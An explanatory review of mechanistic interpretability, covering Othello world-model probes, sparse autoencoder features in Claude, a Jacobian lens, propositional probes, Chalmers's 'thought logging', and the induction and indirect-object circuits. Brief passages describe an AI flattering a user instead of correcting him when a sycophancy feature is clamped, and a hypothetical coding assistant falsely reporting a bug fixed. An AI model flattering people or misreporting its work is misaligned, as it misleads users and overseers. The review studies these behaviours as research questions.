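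The network's predictions changed to suit the altered board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, compared this method with one of their own on 1,000 cases. If the altered board allowed, say, eight legal moves, they took the network's top eight predictions and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves left out. The network averaged 2.72 errors without an edit and 0.12 with Li and colleagues' method. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

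These experiments are evidence that the network uses the internal state, and they come close to showing misrepresentation. After the edit, the state represents a black disc on E6 when the real disc is white, and the network's predictions are wrong for the real game in the way one would expect from the altered board. But the experimenters caused this error. A more natural test would be to take the rare illegal moves the network makes on its own and check whether the probe decodes a mistaken board on which those moves would be legal.

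#### "Mine" and "yours"

Nanda and colleagues found that Li and colleagues were right that the model represents the board, but had described the contents of the tiles in the wrong terms. Nanda's team trained linear probes to classify each tile as empty, holding a disc of the player about to move ("mine") or holding one of the opponent's ("yours"). These probes classified up to 99.6% of tiles correctly. In the same comparison, linear probes for black, white and empty never got above 75%.

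The choice of labels matters because a linear probe can only add up weighted activations. Let *m* be +1 if a disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and let *t* be +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. The disc is black if *m* × *t* = +1 and white if it is −1, but no weighted sum of *m* and *t* gives their product. So a network can store "mine" along a direction while a linear probe for "black" does little better than guess the colours. A probe that identified every empty tile and guessed the colour of each disc at random would be right about 76% of the time, close to what the linear probes achieved.

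A probe with a hidden layer can calculate the product itself, which is the problem Hewitt and Liang warned about. Li and colleagues' probe was accurate, but it may have done part of the work of turning "mine" into "black". (The same difficulty arises with nonlinear alignment maps, the functions that translate a network's states into the variables of a proposed algorithm.)

The simpler description also made editing simpler. To turn an opponent's disc into one's own, Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" direction for that tile at each layer. This left 0.10 errors on average, about the same as Li and colleagues' 0.12. Both kinds of edit work, so they don't show whether the content is "mine" or "black". The success of the linear probe favours "mine", as does the finding that some attention heads attend only to moves by the player about to move, and others only to the opponent's.

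Other networks also represent the board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Mistral. They recovered the board layout without supervision, with up to 99% accuracy, and found that the models' board features were very similar.

#### How the network works out the board

The network can't update the board move by move, as a person would, because that would take about one layer per move. A game has up to 60 moves, and the network has eight layers. It has to combine the earlier moves in another way.

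Empty tiles are easy to identify, because a tile stays occupied once someone has played on it. Nanda and colleagues found that attention heads in the first layer pass along information about which moves have been played. A probe for empty tiles was 76.8% accurate before those heads and 98.9% accurate after them.

Ownership is harder to compute. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) used features found by a sparse autoencoder to trace one example, in which the network has to compute who owns several discs at move 8. The disc on D2 was white at move 6. The same player makes moves 6 and 8, so the disc is "mine" both times, and attention can copy the information directly. Other discs were black at move 7, which made them "mine" because it was the other player's turn. At move 8 they are "yours", and a different attention head brings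 in the information about them.

Some neurons follow rules for small parts of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes one, identified in earlier work, that becomes active when the last move was A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It then pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule is approximate, because whether discs change colour depends on whose they are, and this neuron detects only that the tiles are occupied. Neurons in later layers respond to patterns of discs that make a particular move legal.

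Nanda and colleagues' probes identified what the network represents but did not settle how it chooses a move, and it may have ways to find legal moves without using its representation of the board. They compared the earliest layer at which the probes read the whole board correctly with the earliest layer at which the network had the right legal moves. From about the middle of the game, the moves sometimes came first, and this became more common towards the end. By then most empty tiles are legal moves, so the network may be able to find them with a simpler procedure. But editing the network's representation of the board late in the game still changed the moves, with only 0.11 errors on average. They suggest that the network has several circuits for the task and that the board representation is part of one of them.

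### When easy features take up most of the activity

The Othello board was easy to look for because researchers already knew the game has one. In *Representation biases* (2025), Lampinen and colleagues consider cases where researchers don't know in advance what a network computes. They argue that some features take up a large share of a network's activations because they are easy to compute, while harder features can be difficult to detect even if the network depends on them.

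For example, suppose a network computes two independent yes-or-no properties, one easy and one hard, each true half the time. One unit stores the easy property as +10 or −10, and another stores the hard one as +1 or −1. The next layer multiplies the easy unit by 0.1 and the hard one by 1, so both have the same influence on the output. The easy property still accounts for about 99% (100/101) of the variance in the activations. A researcher who summarised the activations by their largest sources of variation would see almost only the easy property.

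Comparisons between networks can go wrong for the same reason. Lampinen and colleagues found that networks trained on both an easy and a hard task looked very similar inside to networks trained on the easy task alone. The similarity was real, since both kinds of network did the easy computation, but it hid the hard computation that only one kind did. The easy features also have a causal role in what the networks do, so a researcher could identify them correctly, confirm their role by intervening, and still miss the hard computation.

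A probe trained on the right labels can find a weak signal, but someone first has to think of the property to look for. Lampinen and colleagues could measure the role of their nonlinear feature only because they knew every pattern the network might use to represent it. They consider this impractical for most natural systems.

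## When is a feature a concept, and are concepts enough?

A sparse autoencoder, unlike a probe, learns its features from a network's activations without labels. The researcher still has to work out what each feature responds to and whether it is a concept.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A layer of a language model has thousands of units, but the model stores information about far more people, places and ideas than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, it represents them as directions that are almost at right angles to each other. A space with many dimensions has room for far more of these directions than it has dimensions, and they interfere little as long as few are active at once.

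A sparse autoencoder is a separate network with two layers that tries to recover these directions. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used, the first layer takes an activation vector *h* and computes an activity for each feature:

$$f_i(h) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot h + b_i)$$

Here *e*ᵢ is a list of learned weights and *b*ᵢ a learned constant. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either silent or active to some positive degree. The second layer gives each feature a direction *d*ᵢ and rebuilds the activation vector by adding up the directions in proportion to the activities, plus a learned constant vector *c*:

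$$\hat{h} = c + \sum_i f_i(h)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible, on average over many activation vectors:

$$L = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(h)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first term measures how far the rebuilt vector is from the original. The second penalises activity, which pushes most features to zero for any given token, and λ sets the balance between the two. The penalty includes the length of *d*ᵢ because otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty to almost zero by shrinking every activity and lengthening every direction to compensate.

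Suppose, for example, that an activation vector is (3, 4), and the autoencoder has a "bridge" feature that points along (1, 0) and a "San Francisco" feature that points along (0, 1). Activities of 3 and 4 rebuild the vector exactly, for a penalty of 7λ. A "Golden Gate Bridge" feature that points along (0.6, 0.8) could also rebuild it exactly with an activity of 5, for a penalty of 5λ. Because this lowers the penalty, training favours a separate feature for a common combination if there is room for one, whether or not the model itself treats the bridge as a single thing.

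### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

Templeton and colleagues, at Anthropic, trained three sparse autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. Their dictionaries, the sets of features that the autoencoders learned, had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. The activations rebuilt from these features left up to 35% of the variance in the originals unexplained. In the largest dictionary, 65% of the features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, which left about 12 million in use.

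The Golden Gate Bridge feature comes from the largest dictionary. The texts that activate it most strongly nearly all mention the bridge, while similar bridges and other tourist attractions activate it weakly. It also responds to photographs of the bridge, although the autoencoder's training data contained only text. When Templeton and colleagues gave the model the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in languages including Japanese, Russian and Greek, this feature had the highest average activation in every language.

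They then clamped the feature, holding it at ten times its highest normal activity, and the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. The study therefore has evidence of both information and use, the first two of Harding's conditions for representation. But clamping pushed the feature far outside its normal range, so the result is better evidence of how the direction can change the model's output than of what it ordinarily does. Templeton and colleagues also found it hard to measure whether a feature responds every time its concept comes up, partly because a feature may stand for something narrower than its label.

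### A concept or a disposition?

Chalmers doubts that another feature in the study, which concerns sycophantic praise, represents the concept of sycophancy. He describes it as active when the model is being sycophantic, and points out that a system can be sycophantic without having the concept, just as a toddler can be stubborn without knowing what stubbornness is. The feature might instead mark a disposition of the model. He prefers the neutral word "feature", which leaves open whether it corresponds to a concept, a trait of the system, a whole proposition (such as that some code is unsafe) or an attitude such as uncertainty.

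The examples in the original study don't quite fit his description. The texts that activate the feature most strongly are lines in which characters flatter an emperor or a master, and the autoencoder's training data included no conversations in the format Claude uses as an assistant. So the feature responds to flattery by anyone in the text the model reads. Clamping the feature to five times its maximum also made Claude flatter a user. When the user claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses", Claude called him an unmatched genius instead of correcting him.

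A concept of flattery could have both effects, but so could a simpler marker of flattering style in the current text. To tell them apart, researchers could check whether the feature responds to an essay about courtiers that contains no flattery, and whether it helps the model recognize that a courtier's praise is insincere. Templeton and colleagues report evidence like the first for a different feature, which responds both to code with security flaws and to abstract discussions of such flaws.

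### What a concept does

A thermostat's sensor represents the temperature, but its state can only switch the heating on or off. A person who has the concept of temperature can use it to talk about fevers, ovens and winters, and can infer from a reading of −5°C that the pond may have frozen. A feature is therefore more plausibly a concept if the model uses it in many contexts, combines it with other concepts and draws inferences with it.

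Two features that respond to computer code do well by this standard. One activated on the misspelt variable name "rihgt" in three programming languages, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also responded to division by zero and to invalid inputs. When Templeton and colleagues clamped it to a high value while the model read correct code, the model predicted an error message. When they clamped it to a strongly negative value while the model read faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have produced without the fault.

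The other feature responds to functions that add numbers, including functions that add only indirectly. When the function "bar" only called another function, the feature responded to "bar" if the other function added its inputs, but not if it multiplied them. The feature therefore cannot simply be detecting a plus sign near the word "bar". Clamping the feature while the model processed a program that multiplies 1 by 2 made the model output 3, with an explanation that the function returns a sum. "Plus" is one of Chalmers's examples of a concept, and these results are fairly good evidence that the model has it.

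To study inference, Templeton and colleagues asked the model to complete "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". They switched off each active feature in turn and measured how much this reduced the model's preference for the right answer, "Sacramento", over "Albany". The five features with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, the team he played for. When they asked about his team's biggest rival instead, the Bryant and Lakers features again had the largest effects, but the California and Los Angeles features had little effect. The model used some of the same features in both inferences, and relied on the ones each question needed.

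This evidence is better than the clamping result in one respect, because the features were active at their normal levels until the experimenters removed them. The Lakers feature was only the 70th most active across the prompt, so a researcher reading a list of the most active features would probably not have reached it. Templeton and colleagues admit that the example is somewhat cherry-picked. For some other prompts, the features that mattered were mostly about the words of the input or output and revealed no interesting intermediate steps.

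### One model, many dictionaries

The three dictionaries give different lists of Claude's concepts. A single "San Francisco" feature in the smallest dictionary corresponds to two features in the middle one and eleven in the largest, each for something more specific. This is called feature splitting. It differs from the way people have concepts at several levels, such as "dog" and "poodle", because a larger dictionary can replace a general feature with several narrow ones, whereas a person who learns about poodles keeps the concept of a dog.

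A larger dictionary can also contain features that have no counterpart in a smaller one. The two larger dictionaries had a group of features for earthquakes, and Templeton and colleagues found nothing similar near them in the smallest. Even the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could name them all.

Whether a dictionary has a feature for a concept seems to depend mainly on how often the concept occurs. A dictionary became more likely than not to have one when the concept's frequency was slightly below one divided by the dictionary's number of working features. A concept that occurs once in a billion words would therefore need a dictionary with roughly a billion working features. The model may still have a concept that the dictionary has no feature for. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which two features could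 pick out together, one for large cities that are not capitals and one for places in New York State.

The choice between one feature and two for New York City is the same as in the example of the vector (3, 4). Training favors whichever option gives the lower loss with the number of features available, so several dictionaries can describe the same activations reasonably well with different lists of features. No single dictionary can be *the* list of the model's concepts. Like maps at different scales, different dictionaries can all be useful, but a map can be checked against the landscape. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they have no such ground truth and don't know how best to trade accuracy against sparsity. They also warn that messy splitting could mislead researchers, for example if dictionaries grouped ideas about AI or dishonesty differently.

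Interventions can partly show whether the model itself uses the grouping a feature represents, or whether that grouping is only a convenience of the dictionary. If switching off a single "California" feature disrupts an inference about California but not other inferences, then the model's later layers depend on something close to that feature.

### Features that only look like concepts

A feature can have a clear label without reflecting anything the model has learned. An untrained language model with random weights still turns the word "bridge" into the same initial vector every time, so a sparse autoencoder trained on its activations could find a feature that responds to "bridge". The feature would look interpretable because of a pattern in the text.

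Templeton and colleagues found that their features were more interpretable on average than the same model's neurons. This doesn't address the worry about random networks, but a comparison with an untrained model would, like the one Li and colleagues made for their Othello probes. Steering also helps address it, because pushing activations along a "bridge" direction would not make an untrained network talk sensibly about bridges. The feature for indirect addition is also harder to dismiss, since the word "bar" means nothing until the model has followed the definitions.

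The labels are another source of error. Researchers cannot read examples for millions of features, so Templeton and colleagues had Claude models write descriptions and rate how well they fitted. Chalmers finds it somewhat questionable to use Claude's own judgements to interpret Claude. Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* that researchers have to impose abstractions on a model to make it legible, and that people can then mistake those abstractions for the model's own concepts. The sycophancy feature illustrates this, because how we understand it depends so much on the word somebody chose for it. The objection is weaker when an intervention could have proved the label wrong. If clamping the "addition" feature had made the model subtract, researchers would have had to change the label.

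### Concepts that people lack

Some of a model's concepts may have no human equivalent. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* points out that networks often solve problems in unintuitive ways, using concepts that are not obvious to people. A researcher who finds a feature for such a concept might give it the nearest familiar label, which would sometimes be wrong, or discard it as noise.

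Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that interpretability depends on a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. It states that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise to new cases. People needn't have the necessary concepts already. Physicists had to invent the concept of entropy, which students still learn. Ayonrinde has proposed teaching people machine concepts in a similar way, and Chalmers accepts that researchers may need new notation for thoughts that no human sentence expresses. But if a concept took too long to learn, or if no person could learn it at all, an accurate list of the model's concepts would contain entries that nobody could understand.

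### Concepts a model is ready to put into words

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic published a method that finds features in a different way. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from the words that an activation makes the model likely to say, either immediately or later on. Suppose someone slightly changes the activation vector at layer ℓ and token *t*. The change carries through to the last layer, at that token and at later ones. The Jacobian, a table of derivatives, records how much each number in the last layer shifts for a small change in each number at layer ℓ. Gurnee and colleagues average it over tokens and over a thousand prompts:

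$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

They then multiply an activation vector by *J*_ℓ and apply the model's own last step, which turns vectors into scores for every token in its vocabulary:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here "norm" is a rescaling step and *W*_U is the matrix that produces the scores. The result is a ranked list of words. The average matters because a vector might lead to a word in one prompt only because of the context, whereas the lens picks out vectors that make the word more likely in general. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, it only counted, but the lens listed "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer.

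The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache and their colleagues discuss the results in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). The representations that the lens finds account for less than 10% of the variance in any layer. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the experimenters replaced its representation of "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked, the model said the passage was in French and gave the franc instead of the peseta as the country's currency before the euro. But it continued the passage in Spanish.

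The experiment suggests that the model represents the fact that a text is in Spanish in at least two ways. It uses one to keep the next words in Spanish, and it can use the other to answer questions about greetings, currencies and anything else connected with Spain. A probe for "Spanish" might succeed by reading either, and both would pass a test of whether a representation carries the information and whether the model uses it. Only the second can be used for the range of tasks expected of a concept, so the method can separate concepts from narrower representations of the same thing.

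Models count the characters in a line because the count helps predict where the line will break. According to Dehaene and Naccache, this count is also normally absent from the representations that the lens finds, but appears among them when a task requires the model to use it.

The basic version of the method finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, which leaves out many important ones, though Gurnee and colleagues have extensions for longer phrases. The method would also be poorly suited to finding concepts that people lack, since it describes every activation in words from the model's vocabulary. Concepts are also hard to count. Gurnee and colleagues estimated that about 25 can be active at once, but Dehaene and Naccache note that several words may describe one object, and that later analyses found only about six coherent ideas. In the same commentary, Neel Nanda reports that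 he replicated some of the findings on a model whose weights are public.

### Why a list of concepts is not a thought

When Gurnee and colleagues gave the model fabricated search results, the lens listed words such as "fake", "fraud" and "injection". These words could reflect a judgement that the results are fake, but they would also fit the thought that a user might wrongly suspect fraud, or a plan to produce something fake.

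Chalmers makes the same point with the concepts "kill" and "humans". If both are active, the system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Adding "not" to the list of active concepts wouldn't be enough for longer thoughts, because the list doesn't specify what "not" applies to. A system with "not", "kill", "humans" and "help" active might be representing "help humans, don't kill them" or "kill humans, don't help them".

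Even a complete proposition, such as "there will be an earthquake", doesn't show whether the system is treating it as a prediction, a goal or a supposition. Templeton and colleagues similarly warn that a model can have features that represent deception without deceiving anyone.

### How a model could bind concepts together

Suppose a text states that Greg lives in Italy and Anna lives in France. If the model stored this by adding four concept vectors together, the total would be

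*g* + *i* + *a* + *f*

where the letters stand for Greg, Italy, Anna and France. A text that put Greg in France and Anna in Italy would produce exactly the same total. A transformer keeps a separate vector for each token, so it doesn't have to add everything together, but it still needs some way to record which person goes with which country. This is the problem of binding.

Chalmers describes a solution that Feng and Steinhardt found in language models in 2023. When two concepts belong together, their vectors have matching values in a set of dimensions called the binding subspace. In a simplified version, each vector is the sum of a concept and a tag. Greg would be *g* + *s* and Italy *i* + *s*, while Anna would be *a* + *t* and France *f* + *t*. The model can match Greg with Italy because both have the tag *s*, and swapping the countries in the text would swap their tags.

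Feng and colleagues used this in 2024 to build propositional probes. One probe detects names in the activations and another detects countries. A binding probe then matches names with countries by comparing their values in the binding subspace. The method combines the results into a proposition such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy).

Earlier researchers had trained a separate probe for each proposition. Belinda Li and colleagues did this in 2021 for a small imaginary world, where one probe might test whether the chest contains the key. The Othello probes similarly give a reading for each tile. With 100 names and 50 countries, there are 5,000 possible claims about who lives where, so training a probe for each would be impractical. Propositional probes can handle all of them with the same few parts, but errors accumulate across their three steps. If each step were right 90% of the time and the errors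 were independent, the final proposition would be right only about 73% of the time.

Chalmers finds the method suggestive but still far from open-ended. The researchers decide in advance that the propositions will be about people and countries, and they also choose the relation that connects them. The "kill humans" problem may also return, because "Greg does not live in Italy" links Greg with Italy too. A probe that checks only for that link might indicate the opposite of what the text states.

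Attitudes such as belief and desire are even harder to identify. To train a probe for a proposition, researchers need cases where they know whether it is true, which is easy in Othello or an imaginary world with a chest. The probe then finds something like belief, a state that changes with the facts. The facts don't provide the same labels for goals, because a goal can be something that isn't true yet. Chalmers suggests that, roughly, a system desires something when it acts in ways that would bring it about if the system's beliefs were true. To identify a goal, researchers would therefore have to study the system's beliefs and actions together.

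### Thought logging

Chalmers's long-term aim is a system that records all of an AI's important beliefs, goals and other attitudes as they change. He calls this thought logging. In a game of chess, the log might record that the AI has the goal of winning, judges with 80% confidence that moving its queen to f8 will win, and then adopts the goal of making that move. A fuller log would also record which attitudes led to others and which internal mechanisms were responsible.

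The idea has a precedent in philosophy. In 1974 David Lewis imagined knowing every physical fact about a man named Karl, and asked how to work out from those facts what Karl believes, wants and means. Nobody can know that much about a person, but researchers can record every activation in an AI system, change any of them and run the system again, so Chalmers thinks the task is more realistic for AI.

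Existing methods provide parts of such a log. The table applies Chalmers's criticisms, and extends them to the lens of Gurnee and colleagues.

| Method | What it could contribute | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | The states on which a chosen fact depends | Works on one fact at a time, and the results can depend on wording |
| A probe for one proposition | Whether the system's state fits a chosen claim | Someone has to choose the claim and know when it is true |
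| Propositional probes | Claims built from separate concepts | Only certain kinds of concept and relation; no goals |
| Sparse autoencoder | An open-ended list of active features | How the features combine, and the attitude |
| Jacobian lens | Words the model is disposed to say | How the words combine, and the attitude |
| The model's written reasoning | Whole sentences, sometimes including goals | May misdescribe the internal process or leave parts out |

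Although written reasoning looks closest to a finished log because it already comes in sentences, a log made from it would record what the model wrote about itself, which may be false. Chalmers cites a 2023 study in which models often gave false reasons for their answers.

A complete log is also impossible in principle if it includes everything a system is disposed to believe. Someone who believes that Paris is in France arguably also believes that either Paris is in France or the moon is made of cheese, and so on without end. Chalmers suggests logging only the attitudes that are active at the time, or the most important ones. This helps but still misses some differences that matter. One model might store a fact in its weights, while another derives it from two other facts each time someone asks. Both would have the same list of dispositional beliefs, although the second could answer wrongly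 if the derivation failed.

### Can an AI system have beliefs and goals?

Some philosophers would reject the whole project because they think beliefs require a mind, or consciousness, and that AI systems have neither. Chalmers replies that researchers can use a broader notion that doesn't require a mind. In this sense even a thermostat has a goal, such as keeping a room at 70 degrees. This avoids a long dispute, but if a thermostat has goals, then saying that a language model has the goal of deceiving its users could mean very little. The claim becomes worrying only with more detail, such as evidence that the model would look for another way to deceive them if the first one failed.

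Another objection is that language models are too unreliable to believe anything, because their answers change with the wording of a question. Chalmers points out that people also make mistakes. If a model gives the same wrong answer however the question is worded, he would call it a false belief. If the answer varies, the model may be making different judgements at different times.

The content of a belief may also depend on things outside the system. Hilary Putnam argued in 1975 that if people on another planet had lakes of a different chemical that looked just like water, their word "water" would refer to that chemical, even if their heads were the same as ours inside. If so, examining a model's internals would not be enough to determine what it believes about water. Chalmers replies that researchers can include facts about the environment where they know them, or settle for a description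 such as "the clear liquid around here", which will usually explain the system's behaviour just as well.

*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026), a conference abstract, raises a problem that is harder to avoid. In one tradition, a system's beliefs and desires are whichever ones make the best sense of its behaviour and internal organisation. But several incompatible sets may do this equally well. There would then be no single correct log, and a log's entries would depend on the interpreter's choices.

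Suppose a coding assistant reports that it has fixed a bug when it hasn't. It might believe that the bug is gone and want to inform the user, or it might believe that the bug is still there and want to please the user. If a probe shows that the assistant's internal state still registers the bug, that favours the second explanation. Someone could reply that the state isn't a belief, because it had no influence on the report. Researchers could then check whether it influences anything else, such as whether the assistant avoids running the code that would fail. Each such test rules out some interpretations, but nobody has shown that these tests would always leave exactly one.

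## What does it take to identify an algorithm?

An algorithmic explanation identifies the variables a system computes, the operations that produce them and the order of those operations, and it predicts the system's output for inputs nobody has tried. A thought log could lack this information. For example, it could record that a chess program evaluates a move as winning without recording how the program computed that evaluation.

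Identifying an algorithm requires knowing how its parts are organised, as well as what each one does. Suppose a machine has one part that adds 4 and another that doubles. Given 3, it outputs 14 if it adds first and 10 if it doubles first, so someone who knew only the parts couldn't predict the output. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka borrow a definition from the philosophy of science in which a mechanism consists of parts, their operations and their organisation. They define a circuit as a subgraph of a network, meaning some of its nodes and some of the connections between them. Choosing a subgraph fixes the parts and how they connect, but researchers still have to find out what each part does.

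### The induction circuit

The induction circuit is a good first example because its steps are few and their order matters. It consists of two attention heads. At each token position *i*, a head computes three vectors from the residual stream: a query *q*ᵢ, a key *k*ᵢ and a value *v*ᵢ. It compares the query with the keys at the same position and all earlier ones, and uses the results to weight the values. Leaving out a scaling constant,

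$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m)}, \qquad \mathrm{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

If the query at position *i* matches the key at position *j* much better than it matches the other keys, the head's output at *i* comes almost entirely from the value at *j*.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, give the example "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", for which the circuit promotes the continuation "sat on the mat". It works like this:

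1. A head in an earlier layer attends from each token to the one before it and copies information about that token. At the first "sat", the residual stream now also contains the information that the previous token was "cat".
2. At the second "cat", a head in a later layer (the induction head) computes a query that matches positions whose previous token was "cat". It therefore attends to the first "sat".
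3. The induction head copies "sat" to the current position, which makes "sat" a more likely next token.

Once the model has produced "sat", the same steps produce "on" and then the rest of the sentence. The order of the steps can't be reversed, because the key at "sat" contains information about "cat" only if another head has already put it there. This fits the finding that induction heads occur in two-layer attention-only models but not in one-layer ones.

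A model could also predict "sat" after "cat" because it had often seen the two words together in training, but the induction circuit should work for any two tokens. To separate the two explanations, Olsson and colleagues gave models repeated sequences of random tokens, so the models couldn't rely on which tokens often appeared together in training. They counted a head as an induction head if it attended to the token that had followed the current token's earlier occurrence and made the model more likely to predict that token.

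These tests show what a head does but not how it does it, so a head in a large model could pass both and still work differently from the three steps above. Olsson and colleagues chose these tests because the weights of large models are hard to analyse. They also proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, which here means that a model predicts later tokens better than earlier ones because it has read more of the text. In small attention-only models, they had strong causal evidence, because switching off the heads sharply reduced in-context learning. For large models, they relied on correlations, such as the heads and the ability appearing at the same point in training.

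Experiments on somewhat larger models now provide causal evidence. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes switching off all the induction heads in three language models that had to learn patterns in artificial token sequences. Performance fell to chance in the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The model with 3 billion did much worse but still beat chance. Switching off an equal number of other heads made little difference, so the loss wasn't just due to general damage. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues studied two-layer transformers in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) and found a fairly simple structure in the weights that implement an induction head. They also showed that, in a simplified version of the task, the training time an induction head needs to form grows with the square of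 the input's length.

### Working backwards from the answer

Researchers usually begin with a behaviour and have to find the circuit that produces it. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, continues prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer, "Mary", is the indirect object. The model gave the indirect object a higher probability than the subject in 99.3% of 100,000 examples.

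They proposed that the model follows three steps:

1. Find the names in the sentence: Mary, John, John.
2. Discard any name that occurs more than once.
3. Output the name that is left.

This algorithm gives the right answers, but so does the rule "choose the name that differs from the last one mentioned". To find out how the model chooses the name, Wang and colleagues had to look at its attention heads.

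One way to test a head is ablation, which means removing its contribution. Setting its output to zero can be misleading, because later components may depend on the head's average output. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, replacing the output with its average over other sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names. The average keeps what these sentences share, such as where the names occur, but removes information about which names they are and whether any is repeated.

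Activation patching, which Meng and colleagues used to study factual recall, changes a component's output for everything downstream, so it can't separate a head's direct effect on the answer from its effect through other heads. Wang and colleagues therefore introduced path patching, which changes the output only for chosen later components. For example, they ran the model on the original sentence but, for the final prediction only, replaced one head's output with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names. If this reduced the preference for "Mary", the head contributed directly to the answer.

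Only a few heads in the last layers had a large direct effect. Three of them, the "name mover" heads, attend mainly to "Mary" and copy the name they attend to. To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated what the heads' weights would output for a range of names. The input name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

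They then patched the inputs to the name movers' queries to find what directs these heads to "Mary". They found four "S-inhibition" heads (S for subject), which reduce the name movers' attention to "John". When they patched the inputs to the S-inhibition heads, they found heads that detect the repeated name. Some of these attend from the second "John" to the first, and others, called induction heads, attend to the token just after the first "John".

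The circuit therefore detects a repeated name, suppresses attention to it, and then copies the remaining name. The experiments also showed that the position where the repeated name first occurred matters, which this three-step description omits. The S-inhibition heads pass on both the name and this position, but the position has the larger effect, so the model mostly relies on position to determine which name to suppress.

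### How complete is the indirect-object circuit?

The full circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads. Wang and colleagues measured its performance by the logit difference, which is the natural logarithm of the probability of "Mary" divided by the probability of "John". They wrote *F*(*M*) for the average logit difference of the whole model and *F*(*C*) for that of the circuit, with every head outside it mean-ablated. A circuit is faithful if the gap between the two is small:

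|*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| = 0.46, where *F*(*M*) = 3.56

The circuit therefore achieved 87% of the model's logit difference. The model's 3.56 corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of "Mary", and the circuit's 3.10 to about 22 to 1.

A faithful circuit can still leave out much of the mechanism. Suppose a model has two separate circuits for a task, and either is enough to produce the right answer. A researcher who found one of them would have a perfectly faithful explanation and would have missed half of what the model does. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested for completeness. They removed the same set of heads *K* from both the circuit and the whole model, and checked whether the two still performed alike:

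incompleteness = |*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)|

There are too many possible sets to test them all. The gap was small for random sets and for whole groups of heads, but a search for the worst case found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's full logit difference. With those heads removed, the model still had ways to do the task that were missing from the circuit.

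Wang and colleagues had already found one such fallback. When they ablated all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They added eight of these "backup" heads to the circuit. Someone who relied on ablation alone might have concluded that the name movers hardly matter, although they do most of the copying when the model runs normally.

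A simpler circuit, without the backup heads and two heads that make the right answer less likely, had a gap of only 0.1. It therefore scored better on faithfulness than the full circuit, although it was easier to prove incomplete. This means we can't tell from a high faithfulness score which of two circuits describes the mechanism better. The scores also apply only to attention heads, because Wang and colleagues left the MLPs in place. When they ablated every MLP after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task, so the MLPs must contribute something that the explanation doesn't include.

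The explanation led to a successful prediction. If the model detects repeated names, repeating the indirect object as well as the subject should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence that repeated the indirect object's name, such as "Mary had a good day", before the one in which John gives something away. The model gave the wrong name a higher probability in 23.4% of these cases, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated the subject instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the extra text alone didn't cause the errors. The rule "choose the name that differs from the last one mentioned" would have predicted no change.

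But the three-step algorithm isn't quite right either. Taken literally, it would discard both names and have nothing left to output, yet the model still preferred "Mary" more than three quarters of the time. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully understand how the model handles these sentences, and that someone could have come up with the sentences without knowing the circuit.

### Circuits made of learned features

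An attention head or an MLP can do many unrelated jobs, so a circuit made of such large parts may be hard to interpret. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, instead used features learned by a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. A transcoder predicts the MLPs' outputs rather than reconstructing its own input, so its features can stand in for the MLPs.

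In the cross-layer version, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of the MLP at that layer and every later one:

$$\hat{y}_\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W^{\,\ell' \to \ell}\, a_{\ell'}$$

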